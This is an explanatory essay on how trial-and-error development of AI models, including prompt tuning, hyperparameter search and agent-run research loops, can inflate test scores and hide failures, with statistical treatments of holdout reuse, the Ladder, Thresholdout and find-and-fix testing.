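# How Trial-and-Error Development Can Hide an AI Model's Failures from Its Developers

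## What the trial-and-error loop is and three ways it can hide a failure

Developers build most AI models by trial and error. They change something about a system, score the new version on a set of examples, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. This cycle is the trial-and-error loop, and each version they score is a candidate. A candidate may be a newly trained model, a different setting for the training process, or rewritten instructions for a chatbot. Developers don't need a theory of why a change helps, so they can use the loop on almost anything they can score. For the same reason, much of what they know about their system comes from the score.

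After many rounds of the loop, developers can therefore have a better system but be wrong about where it fails. This can happen in three ways. Picking the best of many attempts favors lucky ones, so the winning score overstates real performance (score inflation). The system may fail on inputs that no test covers (untested regions). Developers may also keep no record of rejected attempts, losing both the number of tries and what they could have learned from the failures (unrecorded attempts).

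### The loop in three settings

Developers working on training edit the code that trains a model, run it, check the model's score, and keep or revert the edit. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has an AI agent do this. The agent edits one file of code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts text held back from training. It then keeps or discards the edit and tries another, about twelve times an hour or a hundred times a night.

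*Beneath the Diff* (2026) writes the usual acceptance rule for such loops as an inequality. The agent keeps a change when

m(new version) − m(current version) > ε,

where m is the metric and ε is a margin that allows for noise. Nothing except m enters the decision.

Gains get harder to find as the loop goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public logs of agents trying to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of the changes raised the measured score, but from the sixth iteration on, only 43% did. The average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Some of the late gains may be noise, which is harder to rule out as the real gains shrink.

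Hyperparameter search is the same loop, but developers vary only hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Developers train one model per setting, score each model and keep the best. They may list all the settings in advance or choose each new one based on earlier scores, which is called adaptive choice. *MAGNET* (2026), an automated system that runs such searches, uses a single evaluation set to diagnose errors, select a model and decide when to stop. According to its documentation, the selected model may become specialized to that set.

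Prompt writing is the loosest version of the trial-and-error loop. A prompt is the text that instructs a language model, and changing it takes seconds. In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers who build software around prompts. The developers typically started with a plain description of the task, checked the output, added a rule for whatever had gone wrong, and ran the prompt again. One developer tried each prompt by hand on three or four examples, and on 50 to 100 once a proper test was in place.

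Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, heard much the same from five practitioners in industry. One had spent two months only adjusting prompts. On another team, three developers ran roughly 100 queries through the system and finalized the prompt if the results looked good. These interview samples are small, so they show that people work this way but not how many do. Some versions of this process are stricter. In its automatic mode, *PROTEA* (2026) keeps a revised prompt only if repeated checks on a fixed test suite show improvement and stable behavior.

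### Training, validation and test sets

The standard protection against self-deception is to divide the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set as often as they like to choose among candidates. They don't look at the test set until they have made every choice, and then they use it to calculate the figure they report. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course note, adds a fourth phase, actual use, in which nobody has the right answers to check against. It advises developers to use the test data only once, ideally.

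A score on held-out data accurately estimates real performance only when the model is independent of those data, as Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*. This condition holds the first time developers score a model on an untouched test set. If they then adjust the model because of the score, the next version depends partly on chance features of those particular examples. From then on, they are using the test set as a validation set, even if they still call it a test set.

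Using fresh data for every candidate would solve this. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this the textbook advice in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, and explain that people ignore it because new data cost money or are unavailable, and dividing existing data among a hundred candidates leaves each with about a hundredth. Teams therefore reuse their data. Hardt gives the example of a company that uses one internal benchmark to choose models, tune them and approve releases, and may eventually find the benchmark unreliable.

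### Score inflation: the best of twenty

A hypothetical team writes twenty prompts for a question-answering system and scores each one on 500 questions. Every prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 80%, which is the share it would get right over an endless supply of questions from the same source.

Chance alone will make the scores vary, typically by about 1.8 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)). The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which is 3.3 points here. The team should therefore expect its best prompt to score about 83.3% on the original questions but 80% on 500 fresh ones.

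If the team tries the prompts one at a time and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected highest score rises from 80% after one prompt to 82.1% after five, 82.8% after ten and 83.3% after twenty. On a chart, this steady rise with diminishing returns looks like real progress.

The calculation treats the twenty scores as independent. In practice, a model tends to get the same questions right under different prompts, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, it drops to about 2.4 points. A larger test also reduces it, to about 1.1 points with 5,000 questions and independent scores. The inflation is much larger on a small test. The Cambridge note gives a hypothetical example in which a method's true accuracy stays at 70%, but its score on 100 test items is 64% at first and 77% after eight experiments with its settings.

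Choosing the top scorer did no harm, since all the prompts were equally good, and it is usually a sensible choice when candidates really differ. But the team is now wrong about how well its prompt works. It expects 1,670 wrong answers in every 10,000 and will get 2,000. It also mistakenly believes that some of its edits worked, and will probably build on them.

Nobody cheated, and the developers see the same 83.3% that they would show a customer. They have more reason than the customer to believe it because they watched it rise. Even a team that knows scores can be inflated cannot tell by how much unless it knows how many candidates it tried and how strongly their scores were correlated.

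### Untested regions: what an honest 80% leaves out

A test can hide a failure even when luck doesn't affect the score. Suppose the team scores its chosen prompt once, on fresh questions, and gets exactly 80%. All the questions are in English, but some of the system's users write in Swahili. Accuracy in Swahili could be 78% or 15%, and the English score would be the same. A million more English questions would shrink the standard error almost to nothing but still wouldn't measure accuracy in Swahili. If a tenth of all queries are in Swahili and the system gets 70% of them wrong, its accuracy in use is 75%.

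Two candidates with equal English scores may also perform very differently in Swahili, and the loop gives developers no way to pick the better one. This is called underspecification.

The loop can also make unmeasured behavior worse. Suppose the system occasionally answers an English question in another language because the question contains a foreign name. Someone adds the line "Always answer in English." Four more of the 500 answers now come out right, the score rises by 0.8 points, and the team keeps the line. But everyone who writes in Swahili now gets a reply in English. Nobody measured those replies, so the rule for accepting changes doesn't count the loss.

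The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed had encountered milder forms of this. Eight of the 20 described prompts that performed worse as development went on, often because new requirements led the model to disregard earlier instructions. Three had products that performed worse for culturally diverse audiences after release. Developers are badly placed to catch such failures because they often write the tests for systems they designed, and a case they never imagined will be missing from both. In Lee and Kahng's interviews, the unforeseen cases emerged when colleagues, testers or early users tried the product.

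### Unrecorded attempts: what the discarded versions would have shown

Suppose the team saves its highest-scoring prompt and deletes the other nineteen. A score of 83.3% from the only prompt anyone tried is fair evidence of an accuracy near 83%. But if that is the best score from twenty prompts, it is about what luck would produce when each prompt's true accuracy is 80%. Without a record of how many prompts the team tried, nobody can tell which case applies.

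Deleting the prompts also discarded information about how the system fails. For example, the seventh prompt may have mixed up two customers whenever a question named both. The winning prompt may make the same mistake, but too rarely to show up in 500 questions. A developer who remembered the seventh prompt's failure would know to check for it.

Three of the developers in Liang and colleagues' study struggled to recall earlier versions of their prompts and what those versions had produced. Others kept logs in text files, spreadsheets or version-control software, but some of them still had trouble finding an old prompt. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) reports that users undid and redid the same edits, and suggests that they may not have remembered making them.

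Published work seldom fills the gap. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025) goes through all five of its prompts and notes that papers typically leave this process out. Statisticians use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices about data and analysis that a researcher can make after seeing results, and they usually discuss the problem as one for readers. It also affects developers, because a colleague who joins the team in month three has to rely on what was written down, as does the original developer a year later.

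This looks like the easiest of the three causes to fix, at least where software runs the loop. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that log a hypothesis, a code change, a score and, when a trial fails, a failure label. Such a log would let the team in the example estimate how inflated its score is. It would not help with Swahili, because no trial included a Swahili question.

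### The case for the loop

The trial-and-error loop has an extremely good record. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly every complaint against benchmarks (shared test sets on which developers compete) but still concludes that competing on them "has been the main way machine learning advances." Statisticians wanted access to test sets tightly restricted, but practitioners put them on the internet, and this mostly worked. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, supported real improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade under intense competition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that benchmark-driven research earned its first Nobel Prize in 2024, awarded to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis for predicting protein structures.

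The loop also finds and removes failures. One of Lee and Kahng's practitioners collected the cases that users reported as broken, fed them back into development, and repeated this in small steps until the final test. Lee and Kahng then built a tool that generates difficult inputs for the current prompt and adds each failure to a growing test set. In a trial on simulated content moderators with fixed rules, about 64% of the tool's inputs exposed a real error, compared with 3% of ordinary generated inputs. Developers can therefore use the loop to test kinds of input it hasn't covered, at least those that a person or a language model identifies. The loop also has no obvious replacement, because no existing theory lets a developer predict a large model's behavior from its design.

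Machine-learning researchers argued over this way of working in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award with Benjamin Recht at NIPS, the field's main conference, compared machine learning with alchemy because its methods produced results that its practitioners could not explain. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He compared using only methods that theory can already explain to looking for lost keys under the street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

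LeCun's history is a good defense of building things before anyone understands them, but it has less bearing on whether the builders know when their machine will fail. Rahimi and Recht were closer to that question than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they objected that experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks, or "trying things until they work." They asked for controlled experiments like those physicists run to find out why a system behaves as it does. They did not want less invention, and more theorems were not their main request.

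## What mathematics says about consulting the same test repeatedly

When the hypothetical team scored twenty equally good prompts on 500 questions, its best score was 3.3 points too high on average. Statisticians have also proved general limits on this inflation that hold for any set of candidates. These limits depend heavily on whether the team chose its candidates before or after it saw any scores.

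### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose a team writes down k candidates and then scores all of them on the same n test cases, a random sample from some source. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far chance can move a single score: the probability that a candidate's test score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). But the team will pick the highest scorer, which may well be the candidate with the largest error, so it needs a limit that covers all k at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), which is where Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin their analysis. Calling this probability δ and solving for ε gives

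error ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ), for all k candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 20 prompts, 500 questions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 8.2 points. It is larger than 3.3 because it holds in 19 cases out of 20, not just on average, and for prompts of any quality. It also grows very slowly with the number of prompts, reaching only 11.7 points for 20,000. To keep the limit the same, the test needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Developers who list a thousand hyperparameter settings in advance and try them all can therefore be fairly confident in their scores if their test is large.

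### When scores guide the next candidate

Hoeffding's inequality requires each candidate prompt to be independent of the test cases, and most trial-and-error loops lose this independence at the second step. A team that rewrites its first prompt after a score of 79% would have written something else after 81%. The relevant list of candidates therefore includes every prompt the team would have written after any possible sequence of scores, not just the prompts it tried.

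A score on the 500-question test can take 501 values, so the first prompt has 501 possible successors, each of those has 501 more, and the list contains about 501¹⁹ possible twentieth prompts. The union bound still holds over this list, but it now allows an error of 35 points, which makes it useless. If the team instead sees only whether each prompt was accepted or rejected, every step has two outcomes, and the list shrinks to about a million prompts. The limit then falls to 13 points, entirely because the team sees less about each of the twenty prompts it tries.

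These are upper limits, and a real team might stay far below them, so it takes an example to show that adaptive choice can do serious damage.

### The majority-vote attack

Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are coin flips. Nobody can get more than 50% of fresh questions right, except by luck. A developer can submit lists of answers and see each list's exact score, and proceeds as follows:

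1. Submit 2,500 lists of random answers.
2. Keep every list that scores above half. In each of the others, reverse all the answers, so that it scores above half too.
3. Answer each question the way most of the 2,500 lists now answer it.

A random list's score differs from 50% by about 0.4 percentage points on average. After step 2, all these differences are in the positive direction, so the average list is right on 50.4% of the test questions. Each question therefore gets about 1,260 correct votes out of 2,500 on average, ten more than half. The number of correct votes varies with a standard deviation of 25, so a lead of ten is 0.4 standard deviations, and the majority is right about 65% of the time on the test questions, compared with 50% on fresh ones.

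| Random lists submitted | Expected score of the best single list | Expected score of the majority | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 51.7% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

For 2,500 fixed candidates and 10,000 questions, the union bound allows an error of up to 2.4 points. The random lists stay within that limit, and only the final list exceeds it, because the developer built it from the others' scores. Dwork and colleagues also point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a single adaptive step is enough to cause this. With k lists and n questions, the majority vote's score is inflated by roughly √(k/n)/π while the inflation is still small, so using four times as many lists doubles it. Doubling the limit for fixed candidates requires raising their number to roughly the fourth power.

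The attack comes from Blum and Hardt, whose version discards the lists that score below half and would reach about 61% here. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attack works as long as scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions, so only coarse rounding helps. For 10,000 questions, that threshold is one percentage point. The competition platform Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to prevent the attack on any test with fewer than ten billion questions.

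Many developers look for weak signals and combine them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst doing this with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples (data kept out of training) and 10,000 features, all pure noise. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data. The error came from checking features on the holdout data before using them, which looks like good practice. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, work through a similar example and describe it as a mistake that an honest but careless scientist could make.

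The attack gets weaker when questions have more possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, after k submissions to a test of n questions with m possible answers each, no attack can inflate the score by more than about √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred possible answers and few enough submissions, the limit is about a tenth of that for yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice benchmark with four options gets much less protection.

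### Short messages cannot carry much overfitting

Counting possible histories also suggests a remedy, which is to limit how much information flows from the test back to the developer. Dwork and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the final candidate depends on the test only through a message that can take M different values. For each fixed value, the candidate is fixed too, and its score is misleading with probability at most β. The overall probability of a misleading score is then at most M·β, by the union bound over messages. A message of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so the limit on the error becomes

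error ≤ √( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is the description-length bound. On 10,000 test cases, it limits score inflation to 2.3 points for a 10-bit message and 6 points for a 100-bit one. The majority-vote attack needs one bit for each of its 2,500 lists, to record whether the list is above or below half. For 2,500 bits, the bound allows 29 points of inflation, and the attack achieves about 15.

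A developer who sees which of the 500 answers were wrong receives up to 500 bits of information. By the same formula, the limit then rises to 59 points, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Yet prompt writers improve their prompts mainly by looking at what went wrong. They can do this safely on one set of questions if they take the final score from another.

The message can be the final candidate itself rather than a record of everything the developer saw, provided that someone fixed the encoding before anyone used the test. If a language model chosen in advance can encode the winning prompt in 150 bits, the limit on 10,000 cases is 7.3 points, whether the team tried ten prompts or ten million. On 500 cases it is 33 points, so the argument is useful only with a large test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies this idea in AI agents that do machine-learning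 research, credits Arora and Zhang with a version for trained models. In 2021 they proposed counting the bits needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from reuse of the test.

Nakkiran and Błasiok build a procedure on the same principle. A scientist explores one part of the data freely, proposes a hypothesis, and learns from the holdout set only whether the hypothesis passed. Because the scientist stops after a few passes, nearly all the answers are "fail," and a short list of the passes describes the whole history. If the scientist tests s hypotheses and stops after j passes, and each false hypothesis had probability p of passing, the probability of accepting any false one is at most sʲ·p. The holdout set therefore needs to grow only with j times the logarithm of s. The drawback is that the scientist doesn't learn how close a failed hypothesis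 came to passing, which is often the most useful thing to know in the trial-and-error loop.

### The Ladder: publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt wanted a leaderboard that would stay accurate however cleverly people used it. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps the best score so far and a margin η, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test set.
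2. If it beats the best score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of η, and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A participant whose submission falls short learns only that it fell short. With a margin of 2 points, the score can improve at most about 50 times between 0% and 100%. A list of when each improvement came and what the new score was describes the whole history, so the description-length argument applies however many submissions there were.

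Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays within roughly (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, up to a constant factor. For 10,000 test cases, that expression is 12 points after 2,500 submissions, only slightly less than the majority-vote attack gains against exact scores, and 13 points after a million. The guarantee is therefore weak for a test of this size, but it barely weakens further as submissions accumulate. They also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(ln(k)/n), even for candidates fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder*, a 2017 follow-up, narrows the gap between these two bounds with a version that adds noise, and notes that choosing hyperparameters and deciding when to stop training are problems of the same form.

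The Ladder did much better in experiments than its proof guarantees. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets its margin to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best. They ran the majority-vote attack on 4,000 leaderboard labels. When the leaderboard gave nearly exact scores, the reported scores drifted far from the true accuracy. With the Ladder, the error stayed about as small as for the best of k random guesses, even after they adapted the attack to the Ladder. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so k random guesses produce only about ln(k) records to exploit.

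They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps among the top ten that were not statistically significant. Because that competition had little overfitting to begin with, the replay shows only that hiding most scores did little harm to the rankings. The evidence for the Ladder's benefit comes from the attack experiment.

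The Ladder assumes that each participant has a single submission history. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant holds several accounts, the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company whose developers each run their own trial-and-error loop on a shared test and then pool their results would presumably face the same problem.

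Blum and Hardt also use the Ladder to explain why reusing a test often does less harm than the worst case suggests. People who use a test only to check whether their latest version scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. This may partly explain why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a different reason, which is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so lucky differences between them are less likely.

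An automated loop that keeps a change only if the score rises by more than a margin has an acceptance rule like the Ladder's. The Ladder's protection applies only if the loop reveals nothing else about the test results. A developer or AI agent that uses the scores of rejected versions to decide what to try next loses that protection. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tries to close this gap for AI agents that modify themselves. Its method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether a new version was promoted, and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of these decisions.

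### The reusable holdout: comparing scores and adding noise

Developers often want an actual number for each candidate, and the Ladder gives them one only for a new record. Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this purpose. The developer may do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, Thresholdout does the following:

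1. Compute the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

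The noise works because attacks depend on tiny differences in score. In the majority-vote example, the developer relied on scores that typically differed from 50% by only half a point. If every score came with independent noise of about 2 points, the developer would often misjudge which lists had truly scored above 50%, and the majority vote would reach only about 54% instead of 65%. An honest developer looking for a 5-point improvement could still see one.

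The theory behind the noise comes from research on privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example in the data barely changes the probability of any output. Researchers developed this condition to protect people in a database, but it also prevents overfitting, because a developer can't fit the quirks of individual test cases without learning something about them. The protection holds however the developer later uses the answers, and it weakens gradually and predictably as the number of answers grows.

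Dwork and colleagues compare how much data is needed to answer m questions about a dataset to a fixed accuracy. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of m. If each question may depend on earlier exact answers, it must grow in proportion to m. Adding independent noise to every answer reduces this to about the square root of m, so, as Hardt explains, developers can use a holdout set of n examples about n² times. The Thresholdout algorithm allows even more uses if most candidates don't overfit the training set, because only the ones that overfit count toward the limit.

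In the simulation with 10,000 noise features, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%. The score it reported could be off by up to 4 points, since that was the threshold. In a second simulation, 20 of the features carried real information, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

However, the simulations used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires. To guarantee 1,000 answers to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout examples. Giving each of the 1,000 candidates a fresh test set would take only about 2 million in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants are not meant for direct use, and the theorem becomes more favorable as the number of candidates grows. But a team that uses Thresholdout with practical settings is relying on the simulations and the general idea, and has no guarantee for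 its own test.

### Tests with several scores

The Ladder depends on there being one best candidate. Developers of language models usually look at many scores, such as those for mathematics, coding, translation, safety and cost, and different users weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how this affects the guarantees. In their model, a benchmark has a fixed number of criteria, and after each submission someone may ask for the best score so far under any weighting of them.

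With several criteria, many more submissions can set a record. One example compares three models by their error rates on two tasks. Model A has error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, model B has 0.4 and 0.4, and model C has 0.9 and 0.1. If the two tasks count equally, B's average error of 0.4 improves on A's 0.5, and C's average of 0.5 does not improve on B's. If only the second task counts, C is the best by a wide margin. Each record reveals information about the test, and the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

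For any fixed number of criteria, the size of the test must grow with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions, as it does for candidates fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times the logarithm of k, the test must grow with the square root of k. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. The theorem leaves the constants open, so it can't be used to calculate how many criteria are too many for a given benchmark. No method can avoid the square-root growth, even by adding noise or publishing only the name of the approximate winner. Restricting users to one criterion at a time helps, because the test then needs to grow this fast only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

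Allouah and Duchi then adapted the majority-vote attack to four public language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each: LiveBench, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and two versions of HELM. Each submission was a router, a random rule for sending each question to one of two existing language models. They chose this pair because the two models tended to fail on different questions. After up to 32,768 submissions (2,048 for LiveBench), they combined the promising routers by majority vote into one final router.

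They compared two quite restrictive kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the router's score on each task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. They called the final router a false winner if it ranked first among the real models on the reused half of the data but not on the held-out half. Each figure below comes from 250 trials.

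| Benchmark | False winners, scores per task | False winners, one overall score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out half in any trial, so all of these wins were spurious. The rates for a single overall score vary so much that their average of 49% means little by itself. They are also higher than one might expect from the Ladder's guarantee, probably because this feedback had no margin, so any new record counted, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate with one overall score fell from 56% to 8.4%. With scores per task, it fell only to 66.8%. Larger margins hid more false progress but also began to hide real improvements.

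These attacks were deliberate, using tens of thousands of submissions and a pair of models selected to make them work. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But their work weakens one argument for optimism, because the evidence that reused tests stay reliable comes largely from competitions and benchmarks with one main score, and may not apply to a team that watches ten. Separate scores show such a team where its system is weak, but the same feedback makes the scores less reliable.

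### Fresh data from the same source

Every guarantee here applies to the gap between a test score and performance on fresh data from the same source as the test. None of them covers kinds of input that the test leaves out. If the test contains no Swahili, a team that followed the Ladder exactly would still learn nothing from these guarantees about its system's answers in Swahili.

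## Why passing a test says little about cases the test lacks

Developers who want to remove failures, not just raise a score, often use trial and error. They collect test cases, look for the cause of each failure, fix it, and repeat until every case passes. The cases may be customers' questions, input sizes for a GPU program, or harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. The system may still have many failures after every case passes. How many depends mainly on whether the original failures had a few common causes or many rare ones, and developers can't tell which from the passing test.

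### A simple model of find-and-fix

Suppose that failure mode i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of all cases. A team draws n cases at random from those its system will meet in use, and fixes every failure mode it sees. The chance that all n cases miss mode i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and a mode that they miss goes on causing failures at its old rate. The expected failure rate after the repairs is therefore

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, summed over all failure modes.

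Suppose two systems each fail in 10% of cases, and developers repair both using 1,000 test cases. One system has ten failure modes that each occur in 1% of cases, while the other has a thousand that each occur in 0.01%.

| | Ten modes at 1% each | A thousand modes at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in the first test run | 100 | 100 |
| Failure modes found and fixed | 10 | 95 |
| Failures on the same cases after repairs | 0 | 0 |
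| Expected failure rate on fresh cases | 0.0004% | 9% |

In the ten-mode system, each failure mode turns up about ten times, so the team almost certainly finds them all. In the thousand-mode system, each mode has less than a 10% chance of turning up, so the team makes 95 fixes but removes less than a tenth of the failures. The team would need about 23,000 cases to bring that system's failure rate down to 1%.

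A test usually reveals common failure modes, and a very rare one adds little to the failure rate by itself. In a test of n cases, the modes that contribute most to the remaining failure rate are those that occur about once in n cases, and even these contribute only about 1/(2.7n) each on average. With 1,000 test cases, ten failure modes can leave an expected failure rate of at most 0.4%, whatever their individual rates. With a thousand failure modes, the limit is 37%, which is too high to be reassuring.

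The team can tell which kind of system it has if it records the cause of each failure it repairs. The same causes recur in the ten-mode system, while about 90 of the 95 causes in the thousand-mode system appear only once. Dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of test cases gives a good estimate of the remaining failure rate, called the Good–Turing estimate. Here it is 90/1,000, or 9%. The team cannot calculate this estimate if it records only that every test now passes.

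The model assumes that each case triggers at most one failure mode, that the team notices every failure, and that each fix removes exactly one mode and adds none. A fix may remove less than a whole mode. For example, if the team adds a tested question and its answer to the prompt, the system may still fail on every similar question. If the team made all its repairs this way, both systems would still fail in 10% of fresh cases. One fix can also remove many related failure modes at once, in which case the model overestimates the remaining failures.

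The test cases must also come from the same source as the cases in use. If failure mode i occurs at rate tᵢ in the test's source and at rate uᵢ in use, it contributes uᵢ(1 − tᵢ)ⁿ to the remaining failure rate. The failures on Swahili questions in the earlier example have tᵢ = 0, so they contribute uᵢ however large n is.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

A system that fails in a fraction p of cases passes all n fresh cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a team that sees no failures in n fresh cases can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 cases.

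This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't happen. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and uses it for samples of more than 30.

Only independent cases should count when estimating how high a failure rate could be. *ArrivalBench* (2026), which tests whether data-processing programs written by AI agents stay correct over time, found no silent errors under one set of instructions for models in its small and frontier tiers. It reports an upper limit of 7.5% for each tier, which matches 3 divided by the benchmark's 40 tasks. The agents attempted each task five times, but attempts at the same task are not independent, so dividing by all 200 attempts would have given a misleadingly low 1.5%. Caution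 was justified, because models in the middle tier had an error rate of 54.4% under the same instructions.

The rule of three doesn't apply to test cases that a team has already used for repairs. The rule works because a bad system would probably fail on at least one fresh case. If the team repairs the system until every case passes, a bad system is as certain to pass as a good one. For the thousand-mode system, the rule would suggest a failure rate below 0.3%, but the real rate is 30 times that.

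A small number of fresh cases would expose the mistake. If the system fails 9% of the time, the chance that it passes all 50 of 50 fresh cases is under 1%. But once the team fixes the failures those cases reveal, the cases become part of the repaired test too. Drawing fresh batches until one passes inflates the score again, because a system exactly at the 3/n limit passes one batch in twenty by luck.

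### How rare most software faults are

Conventional software gives some idea of how failure rates vary in practice. In a 1984 study, Ed Adams of IBM examined the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) tabulated his results by how often a user would encounter each fault. About a third of the faults caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, so they were found only because many customers ran the same product. The distribution was almost identical for all nine products.

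Like the thousand-mode system, these products had many rare faults, but a few common ones caused most of the failures. The rarest faults accounted for 61.6% of all fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see, while the most frequent accounted for 1.4% of fixes and 53.7% of failures. This pattern favors find-and-fix, because realistic testing tends to uncover the frequent faults first.

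It also means progress slows. In the find-and-fix model with Adams's figures, ten years of realistic use with perfect repairs would leave 38% of the original failure rate, a hundred years would leave 12%, and a thousand years 2.4%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

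Fixes can also add failures. In the thousand-mode system, the 95 fixes lower the failure rate by 0.95 percentage points. But the rate doesn't fall at all if each fix also adds, on average, new failures in 0.01% of cases. Rerunning the 1,000 old cases is unlikely to reveal a new failure mode of that size, because nine times out of ten none of them will trigger it.

According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. They give no figure, and they were promoting a method that replaces debugging with logical proof. But Littlewood and Strigini also take the risk seriously. They point out that most mathematical models of software repair either assume perfect fixes or average out the setbacks, although there is no upper limit to the damage one bad fix can do. A fix may also replace one kind of failure with another. In *ArrivalBench*, programs that kept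 a particular safeguard made fewer silent errors than programs without it in 12 of 13 comparisons, but crashed more often in nine of them.

Littlewood and Strigini then calculated how much confidence a long run without failures justifies. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. A requirement often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To reach even odds of a billion failure-free hours from testing alone, the test would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

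A good track record helps only a little. If a development method has produced nine successful systems out of nine, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance that the tenth will succeed is 10/11, or about 91%. Even this estimate assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

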